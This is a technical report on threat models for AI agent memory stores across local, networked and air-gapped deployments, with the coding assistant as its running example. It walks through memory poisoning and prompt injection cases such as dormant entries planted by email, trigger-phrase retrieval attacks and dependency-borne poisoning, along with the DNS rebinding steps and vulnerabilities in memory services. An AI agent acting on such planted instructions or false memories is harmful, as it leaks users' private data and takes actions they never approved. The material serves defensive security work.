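# Threat models for AI agent memory stores in local and networked deployments

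## What an agent memory store is and who can reach it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools to open files, run commands, fetch web pages or send messages. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so anything it needs to know about the user or the project must be in its prompt. Developers therefore give agents a memory store, a set of files or a database where an agent keeps information between conversations. Software copies selected items from the store into later prompts. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, similarly describes memory as the persistent, addressable record and the model's context window as only a temporary projection of it.

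People build agent memory stores mostly for convenience. In *Memstore*, Hunter (2026) describes re-explaining the same project conventions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the start of every session until he built a store to hold them. After two months of daily use, the store held around 1,500 facts from a dozen projects. A language model wrote roughly a thousand of these, describing pieces of code, when he ran it over every function in his projects. At least about two-thirds of the store was therefore machine-written, which is fairly ordinary for a tool of this kind.

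### One memory, from a file to an action

A memory service is a program that gives agents access to a memory store through an interface such as HTTP or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A developer might first run a coding assistant with a memory service on one laptop, then share it with their team, which might later sell it to other companies. The set of people who can reach the store changes a great deal along the way, even though the software barely changes.

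The developer asks the agent to get a test suite running. The agent reads the repository's README, where one line gives the address of the database the tests need. When the session ends, the service sends the transcript to a language model and asks it to pick out facts worth keeping. The model returns a sentence stating that the integration tests need the staging database at that address, and the service stores the sentence and indexes it for later searches. Three weeks later, in a new conversation, the developer asks for a new test. The service searches for entries that resemble the request, finds the sentence and puts it in the prompt. The agent then connects to the database without opening the README.

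The write path is every step by which that line became a stored memory, including the automatic extraction. Recall is the process of selecting stored memories and placing them in the model's prompt. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory lifecycle into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. It lists four ways for content to enter: the user asks the agent to remember something, a summariser condenses the dialogue, the agent observes something in its environment, or another agent passes a memory along. Only the first requires a person to decide that a particular thing should be remembered.

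Memory stores also merge and compress entries, let old ones decay and evict others. Lin and colleagues point out that if the system distils a bad entry into a general lesson, it may come back with higher priority and more apparent authority than it first had. Sharing can carry an entry from one agent to another, or from a single user's profile into an organisation's common memory. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave behind copies or lessons derived from it.

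Saving to a memory store and retrieving from it can both run unattended. The agent memory mcp project captures knowledge automatically at the end of each Claude Code session. Hunter found that the model often failed to search the store before it acted, so he wrote hooks, small scripts that inject relevant facts into the prompt whether or not the model runs a search. With both in place, a sentence can get from a file into a prompt weeks later without any person, or even the working agent, explicitly saving it or looking it up.

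### When the author of the README is hostile

If a stranger wrote the README and controls the server at the address in it, every step above works the same way.

In indirect prompt injection, material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, contains hidden instructions that the model may follow. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) traces this to the way language models process text. The developer's instructions and a stranger's document arrive in one continuous stream of tokens, and nothing reliably marks which parts are commands and which are data. Memory poisoning means causing false or malicious content to be stored so that it affects later behaviour. The two overlap, but an injection can do its damage within a single conversation without leaving a memory, and a poisoned memory can be just a false statement, such as a wrong server address,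 with no instruction in it.

Memory can add a delay between when an agent reads malicious instructions and when it acts on them. Microsoft illustrates this with a hypothetical case that draws on vulnerability reports from three outside researchers. A user opens a shared document whose formatting hides instructions to leak the user's schedule. The assistant processes the document and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant updates its memory with the attacker's content. From then on, the attacker receives every change to the schedule. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which one crafted email is enough to plant a dormant memory entry, which stays inactive until the user brings up a topic like money or health.

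The delay makes detection harder because, as Lin and colleagues note, a detector that examines one turn at a time never examines the start and end of the attack together. Partly for this reason, Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats memory as a separate layer of the agent's attack surface. Chu describes a retrieved document that corrupts memory and changes behaviour weeks later, with no visible anomaly at either point. Chu lists this among "production incidents" but cites no case, so it is better read as a description of the mechanism.

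In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher describes a documented case closer to the coding assistant, a vulnerability in Claude Code that Cisco named MemoryTrap. The developer clones a repository, lets the agent help, and approves the installation of a dependency. The malicious content then spreads beyond the project to the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, so it follows the developer into other work. Because the developer has to approve the installation, this path takes more than an agent reading a file, but a working programmer would find nothing odd about it.

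### Files, vector databases and services

People use the word memory for several quite different arrangements, and an attacker's job differs between them.

The simplest store is a text file that the agent loads at the start of every session. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), distinguishes two kinds that are often used side by side. Files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md hold build commands, conventions and project guidance written by people. Claude Code can also keep its own notes, which it writes from corrections and patterns it has come across. Anyone can open and read these files, which is an advantage, but their full contents go into the prompt each time, so one planted line takes effect in every session without having to match a query. AAIF also warns against mixing the two kinds, because something the agent only inferred can then carry the same authority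 as a rule the maintainers approved.

A vector database suits memory stores too large to load in full. The software computes an embedding for each entry, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At recall, it computes an embedding of the current request and fetches the entries with the closest embeddings. A planted entry therefore has no effect until a request resembles it. But hardly anyone reads through a thousand database rows, so the entry may go unnoticed for a long time.

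What the database contains also matters. Some systems index original documents and return passages from them, which preserves the evidence. Others, including Mem0 and LangMem, extract and store new statements from conversations. Extraction can introduce errors even without an attacker. In AAIF's example, a user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a permanent preference for it. Once a statement is stored on its own, the document it came from may no longer be visible. AAIF sensibly treats a web page as a source and a note about it as a possible memory, and says neither should gain the authority of an instruction just because it has persisted.

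A memory service can sit in front of either kind of store. Operating system permissions control who may open a file, but a service that accepts requests over a port needs its own way to identify callers, and many have none. Authentication means establishing which person, program or agent is making a request, and authorization means deciding whether an identified caller may perform a given operation on a given record. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that authorization is optional in MCP and that many implementations omit authentication entirely.

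### Something to keep secret and something to keep true

Microsoft describes agent memory as having two roles, and most of the difficulty in protecting it comes from having to account for both. Memory holds valuable information about users, so it needs the same protection as customer data. It also shapes what the agent does, including which tools it calls, so it needs the same controls as any system that can take actions.

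In the running example, a thief who reads the store learns the names of internal servers, the reasons behind unreleased design decisions and whatever else the developer mentioned in passing. Someone who writes to it can choose which database the agent connects to. These two attacks need different defences. The *Security Policy* of codex-agent-mem, a local memory project, says that the project keeps memories in a plaintext database, and it advises users to treat the file as sensitive and keep credentials out of it. Encrypting that file would help protect the memories if the laptop were stolen, but it would not help against the poisoned README, because the service would encrypt the false entry and later decrypt it for the agent.

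A single bug can give an outsider both read and write access. The OSV vulnerability record *PYSEC 2026 2624* describes a memory service with an HTTP server for teams. Even when the operator had switched on an access key, some document endpoints did not check it, so an anonymous caller could read recently uploaded content and upload documents that would feed the agent's memory. Lin and colleagues add availability (the agent can still get at legitimate memories) and governance (someone accountable controls what enters, who sees it and how it is removed) to confidentiality and integrity. These additions are sensible, but they conflict with each other, because a filter strict enough to keep out every doubtful entry will also discard useful ones.

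### Threat models and deployment patterns

A threat model is a statement of what a system's designers are defending and against whom. It has four parts. The assets are the things worth protecting, here the stored content and the agent behaviour that depends on it. The adversaries are people or programs with particular kinds of access. The trust boundaries are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The assumptions are the conditions the designers rely on but do not defend, such as an uncompromised operating system.

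Moving an agent memory store tends to break assumptions about who can reach it, even if the code stays the same. For example, the assumption that only the developer can call the store's port may be roughly true on a laptop, but it is false on a team server.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, sorts MCP deployments into three patterns:

- **All-local.** Client and server run on the same machine and communicate over HTTP or over stdio transport, which means through the input and output streams of a subprocess, with no network port. Security depends entirely on the host, so malware or a compromised package threatens the server as it threatens everything else there. The coalition considers the pattern appropriate for development and personal use, strongly recommends stdio, and wants the server in a sandbox.
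- **Single-tenant.** The client connects over HTTP to a hosted server that serves one tenant, a tenant being a customer or organisation whose data must stay apart from that of others. The coalition requires authentication between client and server, since that is what establishes the trust boundary, and encryption of the traffic.
- **Multi-tenant.** Clients from several tenants connect to one shared server. It needs robust isolation between them on top of identity and access control.

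These patterns are a little too coarse for a memory store. The all-local pattern covers both a subprocess and an HTTP service on the same machine, even though different programs can reach each one. The coalition discusses services on internal networks, and the danger of an intruder moving from one machine to another on them, but it has no separate pattern for these services or for systems with no outside connection. Six arrangements work better, and the coding assistant can be deployed in each of them in turn.

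The memory service starts as a subprocess that the assistant launches and communicates with over stdio. The developer then wants an editor and a terminal agent to share the same memories, so it becomes a loopback service, listening on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach directly. When colleagues ask for access, the team puts it on an office server as a private-network service. A similar product, documented in GroundMemory's *Persistent, semantic memory for AI agents*, listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, and moving it to the local network only requires enabling network access and replacing the loopback address with the server's.

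When the team starts selling the software, the first customer gets a private copy in a data centre, which is a single-tenant remote service. By the twentieth customer, separate copies have become expensive to run, so customers share one multi-tenant service. One buyer installs the software in a laboratory with no connection to outside networks, which is an air-gapped deployment.

The table shows who can get a request to the store, or otherwise affect its contents, in each arrangement. It leaves out authentication, which determines whether a request succeeds once it reaches the store.

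| Deployment | Another local process | Web page in the user's browser | Machine on the same network | Internet caller | Another customer | Author of a document the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprocess (stdio) | Through the files, if it runs under the same user account | No | No | No | None exists | Yes |
| Loopback service | Yes | Possibly | No | No | None exists | Yes |
| Private-network service | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Only if a router or tunnel forwards traffic | None exists | Yes |
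| Single-tenant remote service | Yes, and with the user's rights if it steals the client's credentials | As an internet caller | As an internet caller | Yes | Not through the service | Yes |
| Multi-tenant service | Yes, and with the user's rights if it steals the client's credentials | As an internet caller | As an internet caller | Yes | Yes, with a valid account | Yes |
| Air-gapped deployment | As for a subprocess or loopback service | Only a page from inside the gap | If the isolated network has other machines and the service listens to them | No | None, as a rule | Yes, through imported documents |

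Loopback restricts callers only by machine, so any program on the laptop can connect, including one that belongs to another user account. Under some conditions, a web page can also use the browser to send requests to local services, which is why the coalition prefers stdio. A single setting can move a store from the loopback row to the private-network row. According to the coalition, MCP servers commonly listen on every network interface (the address 0.0.0.0) when their operators need only the local one, so many stores that their owners would place in the loopback row belong in the private-network row.

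Another customer is an unusual adversary in that authentication admits them, quite correctly. Everything depends on what the service does after that.

The author of a document appears in every row. The author never contacts the memory service. The agent reads the document and the write path stores something from it, so the request comes from the right client, over the right channel, with valid credentials if there are any. Disconnecting the network does not prevent this, because the laboratory still imports manuals, software libraries and reports, and each has an author. The m3 memory project advertises its store as "air-gap ready", but this refers to working offline. A "yes" in this column assumes that what the agent reads can be stored in memory. If a person writes every entry by hand, the author has to fool that person.

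### What published threat models leave out

Few memory projects publish a threat model, and those that do draw the boundary in noticeably different places.

agentmem's *Threat Model* takes up fifteen lines. In scope are malformed files, accidental corruption, oversized input, bad paths and misuse by wrappers (programs built around the engine). Out of scope are a privileged local attacker, a hostile operating system and any guarantee about disk encryption. The exclusions are hard to fault, since someone with administrator rights can replace the memory engine itself. But the list of what is in scope consists almost wholly of accidents, and it would be of little use to the team once its store had left the laptop.

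AlphaOne's *ai-memory Security Overview* covers four attackers: an untrusted user on the same machine, a network attacker, a compromised peer server and a compromised language model. It excludes peers that violate the synchronisation protocol, side-channel attacks on the database passphrase, and denial of service at the database. Its security requirements depend on how a client connects. A client on stdio needs no authentication because the service trusts the process that launched it. The HTTP server listens on loopback by default and should never listen publicly without encryption, an access key and client certificates.

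AlphaOne's entry on a compromised model comes closest to describing poisoning. AlphaOne says the worst outcome is bad tags and false contradiction flags, which an operator can reverse. That seems right for a model that only tidies the database, but too mild for a false entry that a coding agent later recalls and acts on. AlphaOne also doesn't include the author of a document among its four attackers. Hunter begins his threat model for memstore with this problem, noting that stored content may come from the user, the model, or a tool result that originated outside.

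Other projects exclude whole stages of the running example. MemBerry's maintainers assume that all callers belong to one trust domain, and tell operators whose tenants don't trust one another to run a separate process and database for each. A team that sold such a product as a shared service would be outside its supported use.

OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory in plain text files, has the most explicit exclusion for memory tampering. Its security policy treats those files as trusted operator state, on the grounds that anyone able to edit them has already crossed the security boundary. The policy therefore doesn't count it as a vulnerability if an attacker writes malicious content into a memory file and a memory search later returns it. It also excludes prompt injection unless the injection bypasses a policy, authentication or sandbox control. This is a defensible rule for sorting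 bug reports, and it makes clear to users what the policy covers. The argument holds for an intruder who can already edit files on the developer's disk. It is much weaker for malicious instructions in a stranger's README, because the agent that reads them already has permission to edit the memory files.

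## Stores on one machine and on air-gapped networks

The developer's agent can edit its own memory files because it runs under the developer's user account. So does nearly everything else on the laptop, which is the main difficulty in protecting a local memory store. Desktop operating systems mostly grant file access by account. If the memory file belongs to the developer and its permissions exclude everyone else, a colleague who logs into the same machine under another account can't open it. The developer's editor, browser and music player usually can, and so can the installation script of any package the developer adds to a project. (Phones are stricter. Android, for instance, gives each app an account of its own.)

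MAG, a local memory server, keeps its database in a folder in the user's home directory. Its maintainers consider it a vulnerability if other local users can read the memories, but they exclude attacks that require administrator rights. Their policy doesn't mention a hostile program running under the user's own account, which is probably the most likely attacker of the three.

AlphaOne adds protection when its ai-memory runs as a background service. A dedicated account owns the database, and the bundled configuration lets the service write only to its own directory. Malware in the developer's account then can't simply copy the database file. It can still request memories from the service, as the developer's own tools do, but it needs whatever key the service requires, and its requests may appear in a log. This protection doesn't apply to stdio, where AlphaOne wants the server to run as the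 same user as its client.

A compromised package can also write to the agent's memory file. Even one added sentence can reach later prompts, and it stays in the file after the developer uninstalls the package. Someone cleaning up after an infection would think to change their passwords but might not think to check the memory file.

### A theft of memory files

An infostealer is malware that searches a machine for passwords and other secrets and sends them to its operator. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hudson Rock, a security firm that tracks these infections, had documented an infostealer that took an OpenClaw user's memory files.

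The malware used a general file-collection routine, not a component built for OpenClaw. The routine collects files with sensitive extensions and folders with particular names, apparently including OpenClaw's. It took the agent's memory files, a file describing the agent's principles and limits, a private key belonging to the user's device, and the token that clients present to OpenClaw's gateway.

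Hudson Rock infers that the memory files likely contain daily logs, private messages and calendar events, because the agent's instructions told it to be bold about reading and organising things. The case is therefore good evidence that thieves steal agent memory, but weaker evidence about what they learn from it. Hudson Rock doesn't report that the malware changed any memories, though the same access would normally allow it. The firm expects infostealer developers to build dedicated modules for agent files, as they already do for Chrome and Telegram. That seems a fair guess, since a general sweep already picks up agent files.

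An attacker with the stolen token could pose as the victim's client, or connect from another machine if the port were exposed. On a single machine, a token keeps out callers who can't read the file that holds it, but malware in the same account usually can read that file.

### What encryption adds

MAG stores memories in plaintext and advises users to turn on full-disk encryption, such as FileVault or BitLocker, if their threat model requires it. Full-disk encryption protects the data on a laptop stolen while switched off. Once the owner has unlocked the disk, the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, so an infostealer with that permission gets readable text. When the laptop is asleep, the protection is weaker, but not absent, because the decryption key usually remains in RAM.

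Encrypting the database itself gives a bit more protection. AlphaOne offers this as an option, with the passphrase in a separate file under restrictive permissions, so malware that copies only the database can't read the memories. The option also encrypts backups, which tend to leave the machine. But the service must decrypt memories to use them, and any program that can query the service will receive them in plain text.

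The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trusted execution environments, which use hardware to isolate a running program from other software on the machine and even from the machine's operator. Its examples, from Intel and AMD, are mainly features of server processors, so they are of little use to someone with a laptop. A trusted execution environment also can't fix a vulnerability in the program it protects.

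### Pipes and ports

Stdio uses no network port, so other programs can't connect to the memory service through one. A hostile program running under the same account can still open the memory file or interfere with the assistant or the service. The coalition also lists hijacking through inherited descriptors, the handles a program uses for its open files and channels. Model Context Protocol's maintainers note that the client and server may run with equivalent privileges, and they don't count attacks between the two over stdio as protocol vulnerabilities.

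A loopback service listens on a port that programs in other people's accounts can also reach. File permissions then matter much less, because the service opens the file for any program that calls it.

Aikido's *claude-mem is vulnerable to Authentication Bypass* (2026) describes this problem in a memory tool for coding agents. Up to version 12.3.2, claude-mem's background process accepted requests without authentication and used the same port for every user, so people who shared a machine could reach each other's memories. The maintainers responded by adding access tokens and a separate port for each user, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github thedotmack/claude-mem v12.3.3*. NewReleases also records that they had removed the tokens by version 12.3.7 because they saw no real benefit for a single user. The separate ports still prevent accidental mix-ups on a shared machine,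 but loopback does not stop one user from trying another's port.

Some operating systems offer a middle option, a socket that exists in the file system and is subject to file permissions. Several programs in one account can share it, and a web page can't connect to it. However, most memory services offer stdio and HTTP because those are MCP's two main transports.

### How a web page reaches a local service

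Unlike most local programs, a browser routinely runs code from strangers. Browsers restrict that code with the same-origin policy, which normally stops a script from one origin from reading what a server at another origin returns. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port.

DNS rebinding gets around the policy by changing what a name refers to. DNS is the system that translates names into network addresses, and the owner of a domain controls the answers for it. van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, sets out the general attack, which works as follows against a loopback service:

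1. The attacker registers a domain and controls its DNS server.
2. The victim opens a page on that domain. The DNS server gives the address of the attacker's web server and marks the answer as valid for only a very short time.
3. The page loads, and its script waits for the browser's stored copy of the answer to expire.
4. The script sends another request to the same name. The browser looks the name up again, and this time the DNS server returns 127.0.0.1.
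5. The browser delivers the request to the service on the victim's own machine. Protocol, name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the service as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read the reply.

Listening only on loopback does not prevent this, because the browser is on the same machine. The service has to check the request itself.

Every ordinary browser request carries a Host header containing the hostname from the requested URL. After rebinding, this is still the attacker's domain, so a service that accepts only localhost and 127.0.0.1 as Host values can reject the request. The Origin header identifies the site whose script made the request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check Origin and refuse the request if the header is present and invalid. It recommends but does not require that local servers bind to loopback and authenticate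 connections.

An Origin check can miss some rebinding requests, because browsers generally omit the Origin header from simple read requests to what they treat as the same site. MCP's current HTTP transport accepts only POST requests, and modern browsers include the header in those. But a memory service may also have an ordinary web interface next to its MCP endpoint, and the Host check protects that interface. Requiring a token would also stop the attack, since the attacker's page doesn't have it.

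The origin check has to require an exact match. Van Ieperen describes ASUS driver software that accepted any origin containing ASUS's domain name, so an attacker only had to use a longer domain name that included it.

Many developers rely on their library for these checks, but several MCP libraries used to omit them by default. *CVE-2025-66414*, published by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a TypeScript library whose rebinding protection was off by default before version 1.24.0. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6*, the Go library had the same problem and now enables protection by default. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559* covers an official Rust library that didn't validate the Host header before version 1.4.0.

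Dynoxide, a program that gives agents access to database tables, inherited the Rust flaw. According to GCVE, a vulnerability database, a malicious page could read, change or destroy the data of anyone running an affected version over HTTP. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, where a page could trigger the server's tools. Van Ieperen discusses MCP Inspector, a debugging tool in which rebinding let an attacker run code on the developer's machine. None of these attacks works against a server that uses only stdio.

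Browser makers have begun to close the route. Chrome 142 put requests from public websites to local addresses behind a permission prompt, according to Chromestatus's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. Van Ieperen considers such prompts effective against traditional DNS rebinding, but the standard behind them is unfinished and doesn't yet cover every web protocol. In a crawl of 45,000 websites, van Ieperen found many requests to local addresses, mostly from bot detection scripts, developer errors and attempts to contact installed applications. People who keep seeing the prompt for no obvious reason may get used to approving it, so a memory service still needs its own checks.

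### A memory service that any website could read

Pluto Security's *Total Recall* documents a March 2026 flaw that a web page could exploit without DNS rebinding. The flaw was in mcp-memory-service, which has over 1,800 stars on GitHub.

The service runs over stdio by default. Users who wanted its web dashboard had to turn on an HTTP mode, and the easiest way to get the dashboard working was to allow anonymous access as well. In HTTP mode, the service also let scripts from any website read its replies. Servers can relax the same-origin policy this way through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), but they normally do so for a few named sites. With anonymous access allowed, any page the user visited could fetch the whole store and send it elsewhere in under a second, with nothing visible on screen.

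OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2625* identifies anonymous access as the key condition. Without anonymous access, the attacker's page would have needed the user's credentials, which the browser wouldn't have supplied under that CORS setting.

A local HTTP service needs to check both the Host and Origin headers. A Host check alone would have missed this attack because the script could contact the service at its proper local address, but an Origin check would have caught it because the header would have contained the address of the attacker's site.

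Pluto Security says that a page could also create and delete memories, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-33010* (2026) says it could modify them. The evidence that a page could read memories is stronger, because the code that Pluto Security reproduces gives anonymous callers a read-only role, which should have blocked writes. However, a later advisory reported that read-only clients of the same service could write through its MCP tool calls, where the service never enforced the role's restriction, so the role may not have blocked writes.

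Users had to choose both HTTP mode and anonymous access, so Pluto Security goes a little too far when it argues that nobody misconfigured anything and that everything the attack needed was a default. But the firm says the documentation steered users toward both settings, and someone setting up a dashboard for their own use has little reason to think about hostile websites. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack with a working proof of concept and reports no victims. The maintainer released a fix for the CORS flaw two days after hearing about it.

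### When a local service isn't local

In HTTP mode, mcp-memory-service also listened on 0.0.0.0 by default. A program listening on that address accepts connections over the network, including office or café Wi-Fi, unless a firewall blocks them. If it listened on 127.0.0.1 instead, it would accept connections only from the same machine. The owner can't tell which address is in use by opening the service in a browser on the same laptop, because localhost works with both.

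Containers make this easier to get wrong. A container packages a program with its own file system and usually its own network, which has a separate loopback address. A service bound to loopback inside the container is typically unreachable from the laptop itself, so developers bind it to 0.0.0.0 there and publish the port, which maps it to a port on the laptop. Docker warns that publishing is insecure by default, because it makes the port available to the outside world as well as to the host. To keep the service local, the owner has to include 127.0.0.1 in the publish setting rather than change the address inside the container.

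Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44830* describes how this affected Nocturne Memory, another memory server for agents. Before version 2.4.1, the server skipped authentication if the operator hadn't set a token, and it listened on 0.0.0.0. Anyone who followed the Docker instructions without setting a token gave every machine on the local network full access to the store. An intruder could edit the entries that load automatically into later agent sessions.

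A service correctly bound to loopback can still be reachable from outside if another program forwards traffic to it. AlphaOne mentions reverse proxies, relays and containers that share the host's network. For these cases, it provides a setting that stops the service from starting without an access key, even on loopback. Any owner can check for outside access by trying to connect to the port from a second machine.

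### Why stdio still needs a sandbox

The Coalition for Secure AI prefers stdio because it eliminates the DNS rebinding risk, but doesn't claim that stdio isolates the server from the rest of the machine. A stdio server typically runs with the user's privileges, so a malicious one can do whatever the user can.

The coalition therefore also recommends sandboxing any MCP server that interacts with the host's files, commands or network connections, or that executes code written by a language model, since such code may contain hallucinations, bugs or vulnerabilities. A sandbox limits the files, commands and network connections available to a program. The coalition warns against treating a container as a strong security boundary and suggests adding stronger isolation, such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

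A sandbox around the memory service mainly protects the laptop from the service. It doesn't keep the developer's other programs out of the memory files. To do that, the developer would need to restrict those programs, for example by installing unfamiliar packages in an environment without access to the memory folder. These restrictions still wouldn't stop the README from the running example.

HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* is a reasonable guide to local defaults, written for a product that manages passwords and keys. The server uses stdio by default, and its HTTP mode blocks all cross-origin requests until the operator lists the sites to allow. HashiCorp recommends keeping the server on 127.0.0.1 and tells anyone who hosts it remotely to add further controls. Operators can also disable the tools that create, change or delete secrets. A memory service could usefully offer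 a similar option for sessions in which an agent needs to read its memories but not add any.

### What an air gap removes

The air gap in the running example's laboratory makes the memories much harder to steal. Remote callers can't reach the memory store. Nobody inside can open a public website, so DNS rebinding from one is impossible, and an infostealer can't send files to its operator in the usual way. If a poisoned memory causes the agent to try uploading a document to an internet address, the upload fails.

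An air gap does far less to keep an agent's memories accurate than to keep them secret. An attack that only has to make the agent rely on false information doesn't need a connection back to the attacker. Suppose a laboratory imports a supplier's manual that contains a wrong calibration value. The agent reads the manual, the memory service stores the value as a fact, and the agent uses it in calculations for months, perhaps long after the laboratory has replaced the manual. The damage is the same whether someone planted the error or made a typing mistake.

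The air gap does make a deliberate attack harder. On a connected laptop, an attacker can reach the local store by sending an email, as in the MemGhost attack. An attacker who targets the laboratory has to get a document through its import procedure, probably can't see whether the agent saved anything, and can't easily send a second version.

Attackers can also compromise a memory store through its model files. MAG downloads its embedding models from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, the first time it runs. In an air-gapped deployment, someone has to carry the files in. A tampered embedding model could influence which memories the service recalls without changing the stored text, and a tampered language model could distort the memories it extracts.

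Infrequent updates on an air-gapped network delay security fixes but can also keep out malicious releases. A laboratory that installed mcp-memory-service in February 2026 stays vulnerable to the CORS flaw until someone notices the fix and brings it in, although only pages inside the network could exploit the flaw. If other users discover a malicious release within a week, a laboratory that updates every three months may never install it.

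The coalition's advice on software supply chains is fairly easy to follow here, because every import should already pass through a controlled point. The coalition recommends verifying signatures and hashes before installation, keeping an inventory of components, and installing from private repositories that scan and approve packages. These checks can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher's software is safe, let alone that a manual is correct.

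Removable media often carry these imports, and they can also carry data out. A memory store is convenient to steal this way because it is often small and already summarises its users' work. Information also leaves through approved channels. If staff send out reports that the agent drafted, a poisoned memory could in principle lead the agent to include internal details, and a reviewer might not recognise them as sensitive.

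### One isolated machine or a whole network

Insiders are harder to exclude, and the risk they pose depends on what is behind the air gap. On a single air-gapped machine with one user, the store is still a subprocess or a loopback service. The main outside threat is someone with physical access, so full-disk encryption is quite valuable. Programs in the same account can still read and change the memories, but new programs presumably arrive less often and face more checks.

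An air-gapped network with forty researchers is closer to an ordinary office network. Any machine on it may be able to send requests to a shared memory service, and a flaw like Nocturne Memory's would expose the store to all of them. An attacker who infects one machine from a USB stick can try to attack the others from it. A web page on the internal network could also target a service on a researcher's own machine. Chrome's permission prompt covers requests from intranet sites to loopback, but machines on an isolated network may run an older browser without it.

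Because the store is shared, one researcher can also import the faulty manual and everyone's agent can then recall the wrong value. Some of the forty researchers may have no right to see each other's projects, and some may have reasons to alter them. The air gap keeps outsiders from reaching the service, but it doesn't identify which of the forty is making a request or determine what that person may read and write.

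## Authenticating reads and writes over a network

The laboratory's shared memory service can tell its forty researchers apart only by something each of them sends with a request, and the same is true of the team's office server and its users. A network address identifies a machine at best, and several people and programs may share that machine. If the service checks nothing else, anyone who can reach it can read, write and delete memories.

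If a memory store doesn't authenticate reads, anyone who can reach it can copy whatever the agents saved, and they keep that copy after the owner adds authentication. The copy also helps them plan a later attack, because it shows how genuine memories are worded and which subjects come up often.

A caller who can write to a memory store can influence later conversations. Chen, Xiang and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *AgentPoison* (2024). They assumed that the attacker could add entries directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base, and they optimised a trigger phrase so that requests containing it would retrieve the planted entries. Without the phrase, the agent behaved almost normally. Later work dropped the assumption of direct access. In the Trojan Hippo attack, the attacker only has to send an email that the agent reads. A service that accepts anonymous writes gives the attacker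 direct access again, so they can store any text without having to get a model to save it.

Deleting memories destroys work and can also change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the team's store contains a warning that a script wipes the customer database. Removing that warning may do as much harm as adding a false memory, and it leaves no suspicious entry to find.

### One request through Redis Agent Memory

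Redis' *Authentication and authorization* documents a fairly thorough scheme for the version of Redis Agent Memory that customers run themselves. Suppose the team adopts it, and the coding assistant wants to save the sentence about the staging database:

1. The assistant sends the sentence with an agent key, a secret string that identifies the application. An operator created the key earlier and saw it only once.
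2. The part of the service that handles memories, which Redis calls the Data Plane, sends the key to a separate Identity Service to find out whether it is valid. The Data Plane has its own credential for this.
3. The Data Plane checks that the key has a grant for the store in question. A grant names a tenant, a store and the permitted actions.
4. It compares those actions with the operation. Saving a long-term memory requires write permission, while searching requires only read.

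The service saves the sentence only if every check succeeds. When the Identity Service is down, the Data Plane rejects any key whose status it hasn't cached. Some agents then temporarily lose access to their memories, which is better than giving unauthorized users access.

With the cache, the service doesn't have to check the key on every request, but a revoked key can keep working for up to five minutes. This delay hardly matters when an employee changes teams, but it is a serious risk when someone has stolen the key, since the web page in Pluto Security's attack could copy a whole store in under a second. An operator who suspects theft should revoke the key and also block the caller at the network.

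The program that extracts memories needs access to the store, as the assistant does. It runs in the background, possibly after the developer has closed the laptop, so there may be no logged-in user whose credentials it could use. Redis gives its background workers their own identity, which they use to read session events and write the extracted memories. They authenticate with tokens from Kubernetes, the system that runs the service's containers. An operator can limit a worker identity to particular stores or give a shared identity access to all of them. The shared identity is convenient, but anyone who takes over a worker that uses it can read and rewrite every store. Redis tells operators not to give worker credentials to applications.

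### Permission to add but not to read

Redis has three permission levels: read, write and full. Write permission includes read permission and lets an agent create, change and delete memories. An agent that only needs to create memories therefore also gets permission to search the store and empty it.

Two narrower permissions would help. Write-only access would let a program add memories but not read any. This would suit an agent that summarises web pages for the team, because a page that hijacked the agent couldn't make it leak the store's contents. Append-only access would let a program add memories but not change or delete existing ones, so the genuine entry about the staging database would remain even if an attacker added a false one. If the service also recorded which program wrote each entry, an operator could undo an attack by removing everything the compromised program had added.

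Neither permission would prevent poisoning, because one added entry can be enough. An attacker could also add so many entries that the genuine ones rarely appear in search results. Upkeep would become harder too. Many memory services compare a new statement with existing ones to merge duplicates or replace outdated facts, and some program with wider permissions would still have to do that work. Error messages would also need care, since a reply that an entry already exists gives a write-only caller some information about the store.

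Because Redis attaches grants to individual stores, an operator can partly limit what an agent can read and delete by using two stores. The agent that reads web pages gets write access to a store for incoming notes, and a separate program copies selected notes into the main one. The agent can still read and delete the incoming notes, but that store holds much less to steal.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

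An agent key is a static key, a secret that works until someone revokes it. Static keys are easy to set up and may be enough for a small team. However, anyone with a copy can use one, and copies tend to accumulate in configuration files, logs and backups. If the whole team shares a key, the service can't distinguish between team members, and removing one person means giving everyone else a new key.

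Requiring an API key does not protect a database if a program that holds the key leaks it. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* describes such a flaw in AnythingLLM, an open-source tool that lets language models search documents. Before version 1.10.0, anyone who called one of its setup endpoints could obtain the key to its vector database. PointGuard AI reports no confirmed exploitation.

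OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, replaces the permanent key with a token that an authorization server issues, typically after the user logs in. MCP's authorization rules build on it. For a memory server, the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) works roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The memory server refuses it with a 401 error and points the client to a document that names its authorization server.
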